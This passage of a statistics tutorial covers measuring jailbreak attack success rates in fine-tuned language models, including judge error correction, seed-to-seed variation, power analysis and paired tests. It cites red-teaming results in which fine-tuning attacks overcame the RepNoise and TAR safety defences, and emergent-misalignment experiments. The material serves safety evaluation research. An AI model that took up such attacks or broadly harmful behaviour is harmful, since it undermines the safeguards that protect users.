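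At low rates, false positives matter most because nearly all the responses are harmless. Take two fine-tuned models with a true ASR of 7% and a judge with a TPR of 80% for both. If its FPR is 3% for one model and 6% for the other, the expected rates are

0.80 × 7% + 0.03 × 93% ≈ 8.4%

0.80 × 7% + 0.06 × 93% ≈ 11.2%

A three-point difference in FPR adds 2.8 points to the gap, while the same difference in TPR would add only 0.2. Half of the responses counted as successes for the second model are harmless. Vennemeyer and colleagues report mean rates between 6.8% and 12.4%, so false positives could matter for their comparison too. Testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

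Published comparisons with human labels show that judges can be wrong in either direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that take audio input, had people label 500 responses without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. They labelled 186 unsafe and 314 safe. The judge flagged 183 of the unsafe responses and 43 of the safe ones, a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 14%. Its ASR was therefore 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the human labels. *SARSteer* concludes that its figures understate the benefit of the defence. That would follow if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the defence, but the 500 labels pool both conditions, so the pooled rates can't show whether they were.

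In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge mostly erred the other way. On 270 responses labelled by experts, it missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones. The reported "false positive rate" of 3.7% is ten out of all 270 responses, but the formula needs those ten as a share of the harmless responses only. The judge's reported precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, was 94.4%, which implies that about 75 of the 270 were harmless. The FPR in the sense used here is therefore about 13%, and the TPR about 87%. Anyone using published error rates should check their denominators.

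### Why errors may differ between fine-tuned models

A judge's error rates depend on the responses it reads. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite work in which the measured ASR fell as responses got longer, possibly because of judge error, and a case of a judge flagging responses that contained only special tokens.

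*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges against human labels. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. These figures understate judges' accuracy on ordinary responses, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The variation between models is more relevant here. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

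Fine-tuning can change the length, format and coherence of a model's responses, and different training objectives may change them in different ways. A model trained on mathematics problems might answer a harmful request with a few lines of irrelevant calculation, while one trained on customer service might politely agree to help and then offer nothing useful. Both responses are harmless, but a judge that reacts to tone could count the second as a successful attack. The judge's error rates could also change with the data budget, so the measured ASR could rise or fall even if the true rate stayed the same. There is little direct evidence on the size of these effects for different objectives, so researchers need to check their own models.

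### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored, researchers can estimate the TPR and FPR and solve the formula for α:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for errors in a test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and give an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Its approximate standard error is

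√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p is the rate the judge measured on n responses, α is the corrected rate, and people labelled m₀ responses harmless and m₁ harmful. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few artificial successes and failures to the counts.

Suppose the judge flags 56 of 500 responses, each to a different prompt, so the measured ASR is 11.2%. People then label another 215 randomly chosen responses from the same model and find 200 harmless and 15 harmful. The judge flagged 12 of the harmless responses (an FPR of 6%) and 12 of the harmful ones (a TPR of 80%). The corrected ASR is (0.112 − 0.06)/(0.80 − 0.06) ≈ 7.0%.

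The uncorrected interval is 8.4% to 14.0%, which excludes a true rate of 7%. The corrected interval is 1.1% to 12.9%, about twice as wide. Roughly half of its variance comes from estimating the FPR on only 200 harmless responses. Even with unlimited judged responses, the interval would be ±4.6 points. At low rates, most labels should therefore go to harmless responses.

The researchers could also have ignored the judge, since people found 15 harmful responses in 215, which is again 7.0%. Prediction-powered inference offers a way to combine this human rate with the judge's scores. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it if the judge flags more or fewer responses in the large sample than in the labelled one. In a later version of the method, PPI++, the size of the adjustment depends on how well the judge agrees with people. For the same data, normal intervals give:

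| Method | Estimated ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 500 responses | 11.2% | 8.4% to 14.0% |
| Judge corrected with the estimated TPR and FPR | 7.0% | 1.1% to 12.9% |
| Human labels only, 215 responses | 7.0% | 3.6% to 10.4% |
| PPI++, using both samples | 7.0% | 4.0% to 9.9% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than human labels alone because it uses the labelled responses only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of them were harmful. With a true rate of 7% and a TPR of 80%, it can beat the human labels only if the FPR is below about 3%, even with unlimited judged responses. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for corrected scores to have a lower variance than human labels alone, though one judge was accurate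 enough on another benchmark.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled responses come from a different source than the test responses. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if the two samples have different shares of harmful responses, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference does not stay unbiased in that case. When people can label a random sample of responses from the model being tested, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

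The labelled sample must include responses that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged responses and multiplied the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but can't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. In the example, where precision is 50%, it would give 5.6%, below the true 7%. The labellers also need to use the same definition of success as the target quantity. That study counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A score meant to measure useful help to an attacker would need a stricter definition.

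Sometimes the question is whether a rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would be expected to measure, then lowers it to allow for chance in both samples. With the error rates above, a limit of 10% corresponds to a judged rate of 13.4%. Showing that the true rate is below 10%, at the usual 5% error level, would require the judge to flag less than about 9.5% of the 500 responses. A model with a measured rate of 11.2% would not pass, although its corrected rate is 7%. Feng and colleagues found that their test would be considerably more powerful if the judge's error rates were known exactly, so estimating them from a small sample again makes it harder to show that a rate is below the limit.

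### One correction for several models

Estimating a judge's error rates on one model and using them for all models reduces the labelling needed, but it can make comparisons between models badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where the first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second. A judge's raw scores put the first model 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The correction increased the error, and the interval still made the wrong result look conclusive.

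The judge could hardly tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its TPR minus its FPR was only 0.09 for that model, compared with 0.38 for the second. The correction divides by this difference, so a smaller difference magnifies any mismatch between the models. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put the first model ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points was still entirely above the true value.

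Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, and the difference in this value between models, each with an interval. A shared correction is not defensible if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and it may still mislead if the interval includes zero but the models are close. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put the first model 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

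At 215 labels per checkpoint, six objectives at six data budgets with one training run each would require 7,740 labels. Researchers can reduce this number by labeling responses only from the models on which the main claim depends, such as those for two objectives at the largest budget. They can leave the other rates uncorrected if they say so and don't base conclusions on gaps of a few points between those rates.

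## Measuring variation between training runs

All the intervals in the previous section, including those corrected for the judge's errors, describe one fine-tuned model. A developer choosing a training objective wants to know about a model that nobody has trained yet. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The copies' scores on one measure of gender bias, a correlation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Testing a single copy on more sentences would have measured that copy's bias more precisely but given almost no information about the other 24.

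A study that measures attack success rate (ASR) with 400 prompts on one training run has a sample of one from the population of runs, which is too few to estimate how much ASR varies between runs.

### How far the seed moved a harmfulness score

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples each. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 20 training runs and 100 checkpoints. They tested every checkpoint on the same 440 harmful prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

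Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. The extreme case mentioned earlier, with scores of 0.73 and 0.82, was the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly. The normal 95% intervals over prompts are 0.69 to 0.77 and 0.78 to 0.86, so two teams using the same data and settings could have published intervals that do not overlap. The choice of prompts probably does not explain the gap, because a list that was too easy or too hard would have moved both scores in the same direction.

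That nine-point gap is the widest of 40 (two models, two datasets, five epochs and two temperatures), so it overstates the usual spread. If the five scores in each group varied with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the widest of 40 independent gaps would still average about 9 points. But checkpoints from the same run tend to score high or low together, so the gaps are not independent and the real standard deviation may be nearer 3 points. This figure includes some noise from sampled responses. The standard error from drawing 440 prompts is about 2 points at these rates. The error from training runs and the error from drawing prompts therefore seem similar in size, and a single-run study reports only the latter.

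Variation of this size can change a conclusion. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the scores from different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher comparing single runs could have found the opposite. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models.

### Defences that held in some runs and failed in others

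Qi and colleagues found larger differences when they repeated the published attacks on RepNoise and TAR. The original RepNoise code kept the training data in a fixed order and always chose the most probable token, so they reproduced the published scores when they ran it unchanged. Such a replication confirms that the code works, but doesn't show how the scores would vary if the data were in a different order.

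They then shuffled the data and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, the highest of the five scores was almost the same as the undefended model's.

TAR's developers reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from about 25% to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy.

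For a security claim, the worst run matters most, but a few runs can easily miss it. If a defence fails in 20% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 80% with one run and about 33% (0.8⁵) with five. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 runs. If a defence holds in all five runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends up to 52%.

### Seed variation in other fine-tuning studies

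Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models for it with two seeds each. They trained every model once on insecure code and once on secure code, had it complete 240 sentences three times, and used a language model to score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the two mean scores. Five models showed a statistically significant effect, one too large to attribute easily to chance, with at least one seed:

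| Model | Effect with the first seed | Effect with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The study would have found emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models using only the first seed, and in five using only the second. Counting significant results exaggerates this difference somewhat, since the 0.99 for Llama is almost the same as the 1.02 for Qwen3-235B. The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five about one time in 16, so this could be chance, or one order of the data may have been worse for several models at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)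 also repeats its training runs, plotting three seeds for each fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

The random seed also affects ordinary accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and tested each run on the same 1,000 items, with no randomness in the responses. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling the items. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their test to resolve.

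Repeated runs can differ because of random sampling during evaluation as well as training. The defence study *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of an identical configuration whose refusal rates after an attack were 20% and 40%. Each rate comes from ten prompts with randomly sampled responses, so the gap is two responses. Evaluating the same trained model twice could easily produce a gap that large. The comparison is still a useful warning, because several differences between methods in that study are of similar size.

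The most direct estimate for a safety rate comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds each, and gave every one the same safety training with two further seeds. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then divided the variation in the share of responses that were not refusals among its sources:

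| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 points |
| Seed of the safety training | 2.1 points |
| Sampling of responses | 0.15 points |

Changing the safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples, but it shifted the rate by about 2 points. Sampling noise was negligible because each model gave more than 64,000 responses. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model trained on each, the datasets ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

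A standard deviation of 2 points is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for the rest of this section. It is a rough one because these models were small, the seeds varied safety training rather than an attack, and the average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, was 53%. Runs might vary less when the ASR is near 7%, where there is less room to vary. The results also show that a claim about models in general requires testing several base models, since fine-tuning one base model many times only supports a claim about that model.

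### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose researchers train R models with one objective and test them all on the same n prompts, with K responses to each prompt. The variance of the average ASR is approximately

variance = A/R + B/n + W/(R · n · K)

A is the variance of the true ASR between runs. As before, B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between responses to one prompt. A fuller formula adds a term, divided by R · n, for prompts that are risky with one seed and safe with another. This term is probably small when only the seed changes. In the models that Chang and colleagues tested, changing the seed of the safety training left the pattern of vulnerable prompts almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98.

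The first term does not depend on the number of prompts, so adding prompts cannot reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the same pattern for evaluations in general, where averaging reduces the error from a random component only if the average covers more units of that component. The effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, do not average out within one design, so researchers have to vary those choices to see their effects.

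As an example, take an ASR of 7% with A = 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 points), B = 0.025 and W = 0.040:

| Runs | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 600 | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 6,000 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 1.2 points |
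| 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.7 points |

With one run, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points. Spreading 2,000 responses over ten runs gives a smaller standard error than collecting them all from one run, even though all ten runs use the same 200 prompts. But with 200 prompts, the standard error stays above 1.1 points however many models the researchers train.

A large single-run study can be especially misleading because its interval looks narrow. For one run and 2,000 prompts, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.57 points. If the result is meant to describe the objective rather than just that run, the correct standard error is 2.1 points, so the published interval would be about a quarter as wide as it should be. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help, since they all come from the same run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026)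 therefore uses the training run as its unit of replication and treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run.

### An interval from three or five runs

Suppose three runs with the same objective have ASRs of 5%, 7% and 9% on the same 200 prompts. The mean is 7% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the standard error of the mean is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval would make the interval too narrow, because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. If run results follow a normal distribution, intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

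The t distribution allows for this uncertainty through a larger multiplier: 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. (For two runs it is 12.7, which usually makes the interval useless.) The interval for the three runs is

7% ± 4.30 × 1.15 points = 2.0% to 12.0%

Five runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval of 4.5% to 9.5%. The two extra runs halve the interval's width, mostly because the multiplier is smaller.

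These intervals account for variation between runs and randomness in responses, since both make the measured rates differ. They don't account for the choice of prompts, because all the runs answered the same ones. For a claim about harmful requests in general, researchers should add the prompt term, B/n, to the variance. With B = 0.025 and 200 prompts, the standard error rises from 1.15 to 1.61 points and the interval becomes 0.1% to 13.9%. Keeping the multiplier at 4.30 is cautious, because 200 prompts give a much more precise estimate of their part of the variance than three runs give of theirs.

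Researchers who test several objectives can get narrower intervals by pooling their variance estimates. If six objectives have three runs each, and the runs vary about equally under all six, researchers can average the six variances and use the average for each objective. The pooled estimate has 12 degrees of freedom (two per objective) instead of two, which lowers the t multiplier from 4.30 to 2.18. Pooling is risky when one objective has a much lower ASR than the rest or its training is less stable. A later section uses mixed models, which estimate all these variances together.

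### A bootstrap over runs and prompts

The bootstrap in the previous section redrew only prompts. Sellam and colleagues extended it to two levels in a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. For one objective, the steps are:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per training run and one column per prompt. If there are several responses or wordings for a prompt, average them first.
2. Draw as many rows as there are runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs may appear twice and others not at all.
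3. Draw as many columns as there are prompts in the same way, and use those columns for every row drawn.
4. Average the scores in the redrawn table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Sellam and colleagues show that leaving out one source of chance can make an inconclusive result look clear. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. Their p-value was the share of redrawn samples in which the difference was reversed, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Redrawing only runs gave 0.005 and redrawing only occupations gave 0.053, but redrawing both gave 0.132.

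The bootstrap relies on having many runs. With three runs, one redraw in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest run three times, and another one in 27 consists of the highest run three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so a bootstrap over the three runs above gives an interval of 5% to 9%, the lowest and highest results. The t interval for the same runs was 2.0% to 12.0%. The t interval is the better choice when there are only a handful of runs.

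### Range, standard deviation and confidence interval

Charts of repeated runs often have a shaded band or error bars, which can stand for at least three different things. Fraser and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both draw bands from the lowest to the highest of five runs. Other studies show the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, or a confidence interval. The following figures assume normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 2 points:

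| Runs | Average distance from lowest to highest | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 points | 2 points | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 2 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 2 points | ±1.4 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 2 points | ±0.9 points |

A min–max band grows as researchers add runs, because each new run can set a new extreme. In contrast, the confidence interval for the mean shrinks, and the standard deviation stays about the same. A study with 20 runs could therefore show wider min–max bands than a study with three, even though it measures the mean far more precisely. For the same reason, overlapping min–max bands are no evidence that two objectives are equally safe.

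Which range to report depends on the claim. A min–max band suits a security claim, where the worst run matters, provided the caption gives the number of runs. The confidence interval suits a claim about an objective's average ASR. A developer who will train only one model needs the range in which that model's ASR is likely to fall, which is wider than the confidence interval. After five runs with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% range for the next run is 7% ± 2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1% to 13%.

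### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose two objectives have true ASRs of 8.5% and 6.8%, a gap of 1.7 points. If training runs did not vary at all and each model answered its own independent prompts once, the number of prompts needed per objective would be

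n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.085 × 0.915 + 0.068 × 0.932) / 0.017²

= 7.84 × 0.1412 / 0.000289 ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. This number of prompts is already several times what most of the studies described so far have used.

If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the number of runs needed per objective is

R = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 2² / 1.7²

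= 7.84 × 8 / 2.89 ≈ 22

The first 2 in the calculation accounts for variation from both objectives. The calculation also assumes that each run's ASR is known exactly, so a real study would need somewhat more than 22 runs to allow for error from prompts and responses. Even with unlimited prompts, a study would put the two objectives in the wrong order 27% of the time with one run per objective and 15% of the time with three.

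The number of runs depends on the squares of both the standard deviation and the gap:

| True gap | Runs vary by 1 point | Runs vary by 2 points | Runs vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points | 6 | 22 | 49 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The small numbers in this table are too low because the formula uses 1.96 instead of a t multiplier. With a t multiplier and the same assumed standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per objective give 80% power only for gaps of at least about 6 points, and five runs only for gaps of at least about 4. The largest gap that Vennemeyer and colleagues found was 4.7 points. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain such calculations for reinforcement learning and warn that the error rates can be wrong when results violate the test's assumptions.

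The estimated number of runs needed depends on the assumed standard deviation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest difference that would matter. Even with ten runs, the estimate is imprecise. If the standard deviation in the pilot is 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.4 to 3.7 points, and the number of runs needed to detect a 1.7-point gap could range from 11 to more than 70. With the same standard deviation from a pilot of three runs, the interval would be 1.0 to 12.6 points.

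Researchers should also divide the runs evenly between methods. In *HARC* (2026), a study of a safety-training method, the new method had three seeds and every rival method had one. If every method has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between the new method and a rival is 2.3 points. Two runs of each would reduce it to 2.0 and also give a very rough estimate of how much the rival varies.

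The cost of repeating training runs depends mainly on the size of the model. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini for five epochs on Dolly through OpenAI's service. At that price, 22 runs for each of two objectives would cost about $1,670, and 22 runs for each of six objectives would cost about $5,000. Researchers may not be able to afford this many runs on large models. They then have to compare fewer objectives, repeat the comparison on a smaller model, or limit their claim to the models they trained.

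## Comparing two objectives at the same budget

Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO, using the same amount of data. They send both models the same 500 harmful requests. The SFT model fulfils 60 of them (12%) and the DPO model 40 (8%). The 95% intervals are 9.2% to 14.8% for SFT and 5.6% to 10.4% for DPO. The gap is statistically significant, although many readers would conclude otherwise because these intervals overlap.

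### Why overlapping intervals mislead

If two independent rates have the same standard error, s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side, so the intervals are separate only if the rates differ by more than 3.92s. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²) ≈ 1.41s, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s ≈ 2.77s. A difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. Independent errors partly cancel, so requiring separate intervals is too strict. It adds the two margins of error in full, as if one rate were too high whenever the other was too low.

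The safer method is to compute one interval for the difference itself. In the example it is

(12% − 8%) ± 1.96 × √(1.45² + 1.21²) = 4.0 ± 3.7 points

or 0.3 to 7.7 points, which excludes zero.

Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared the overlap rule with the standard test in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*. According to Radean's *The Significance of Differences Interval*, they found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the rule. Radean also surveyed the 2016 articles in two political science journals and found that 55% showed overlapping intervals without the information needed to judge the difference.

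Readers who have only a chart of two 95% intervals can estimate p from the overlap. For independent rates, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) suggests that p is about 0.05 when the intervals overlap by half the length of one arm, and about 0.01 when they just touch. Some researchers draw 83.5% intervals instead, because these stop overlapping when p is about 0.05. Radean shows that this works only if the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors.

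A related mistake is to test each fine-tuned model against the original and then compare which results are significant. Suppose SFT raises the ASR by 4 ± 3 points and DPO raises it by 2.5 ± 3 points. Only the first rise is significant, but the two rises differ by 1.5 points. If all three models' rates are independent and equally precise, the interval for that difference is −1.5 to 4.5 points, which includes zero.

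With few successes, the normal interval for a difference fails just as it does for a single rate. If one model fulfils 4 of 60 requests and the other none, the formula gives 0.4 to 13.0 points, because it assigns the second model a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for small samples and mention Newcombe's hybrid score interval as another option. Newcombe's method uses the Wilson limits of the two rates:

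lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

where l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits of each rate. For 4 and 0 successes it gives −0.6 to 15.9 points, so the gap is no longer significant.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

So far the calculations have treated the two sets of responses as unrelated. But both models answered the same 500 requests, and a request that one of them fulfils is more likely to succeed with the other. A paired comparison uses this information. Suppose the responses break down as follows:

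| | DPO model fulfils | DPO model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model fulfils | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| SFT model does not | 12 | 428 | 440 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and applies the ordinary standard error formula to the differences. Here the difference is +1 on 32 prompts, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 456. For yes-or-no scores the formula becomes

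paired SE = √( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n )

where b and c count the prompts on which only the first or only the second model succeeds. With b = 32 and c = 12 the standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 before. The interval shrinks from 0.3–7.7 points to 1.4–6.6 points.

McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements favour one model by more than chance would explain. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, because the others don't show which model is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the 44 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 12, in either direction, would then be 0.0037.

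This exact version of the test tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.0025 here. No version is very informative when there are very few disagreements. Five disagreements that all favour one model give an exact p-value of 0.0625, so the exact test needs at least six to reach significance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise. It also reports an interval with every test, which matters because a p-value doesn't show how large the gap is.

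### When pairing narrows the interval

The paired standard error also follows from the two separate ones:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. In the example ρ is 0.53. The same two rates could come with a different pattern of agreement:

| Both fulfil | Only SFT | Only DPO | Correlation | 95% interval for the gap |
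|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 4.0 ± 1.7 points |
| 28 | 32 | 12 | 0.53 | 4.0 ± 2.6 points |
| 5 | 55 | 35 | 0.00 | 4.0 ± 3.7 points |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | −0.11 | 4.0 ± 3.9 points |

Pairing doesn't narrow the interval when the two models' scores are uncorrelated, and it widens the interval slightly when they are negatively correlated. Negative correlation is unlikely for two fine-tuned copies of one model.

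Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the gain from pairing on many pairs of real models. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models with accuracies near 50% had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing and by 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging many responses per question together reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, so readers can roughly check a difference when a paper publishes only overall rates. This rule may not hold for refusals, because all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness.

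Pairing requires both models to receive the same prompts in the same wording, and the pairs must be independent. If each request appears in five wordings, researchers should average or cluster the differences, as they would the scores of a single model. McNemar's test on all 2,500 pairs would exaggerate the evidence. Pairing also doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses.

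The more serious limit is that comparing one model per objective gives little evidence about the objectives themselves. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommends McNemar's test when researchers can train each model only once, but the test doesn't measure variation from training. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one benchmark more pairs differed significantly than question sampling alone would explain. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed in the previous section, the standard error for the example rises to √(1.3² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.1 points. The interval for the gap between the objectives is then −2.1 to 10.1 points, which includes zero even though McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.01 for the two models.

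### Pairing training runs by seed

Researchers can also pair the training runs. For each seed they train one model with each objective, using the same examples in the same order, and record the difference. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend this design and advise pairing whenever in doubt. Suppose five seeds give these rates:

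| Seed | SFT | DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7% | 2 points |
| 2 | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| 4 | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 5 | 15% | 9% | 6 points |

The mean difference is 4 points. Treating the ten runs as independent gives an interval of 4.0 ± 2.8 points, while using the five paired differences gives 4.0 ± 2.3 points. Pairing narrows the interval only modestly because five differences leave four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for ten independent runs, which raises the t multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. On average, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between the two objectives' results is above about 0.5 with three seeds, 0.3 with five or 0.1 with ten. With very few runs, following the advice to pair when in doubt can therefore widen the interval.

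It is uncertain whether fine-tuning runs are that strongly correlated. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds, but in a simulated economy with learned tax policies. Different objectives may respond differently to the same order of examples. They may also use random numbers differently, so that the same seed produces a different order for each. Researchers should therefore save and reuse the data order, and choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before they see the results.

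A sign-flip test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the objectives were equally safe, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed mean with the means under every combination of signs. Three seeds allow only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, used this test together with a bootstrap interval to judge small improvements in image and text classifiers, with three seeds each. No improvement was significant. Du presents this as a useful safeguard, but with three seeds even an improvement of 50 points would not have been significant. Five seeds are also too few, because the smallest p-value is then 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach significance at 0.05. In the example above, all five differences are positive,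 and the p-value is therefore 0.0625.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Six objectives form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on four datasets takes 60 tests. If all the objectives were equally safe, testing at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.75 false positives on one dataset and three across all four.

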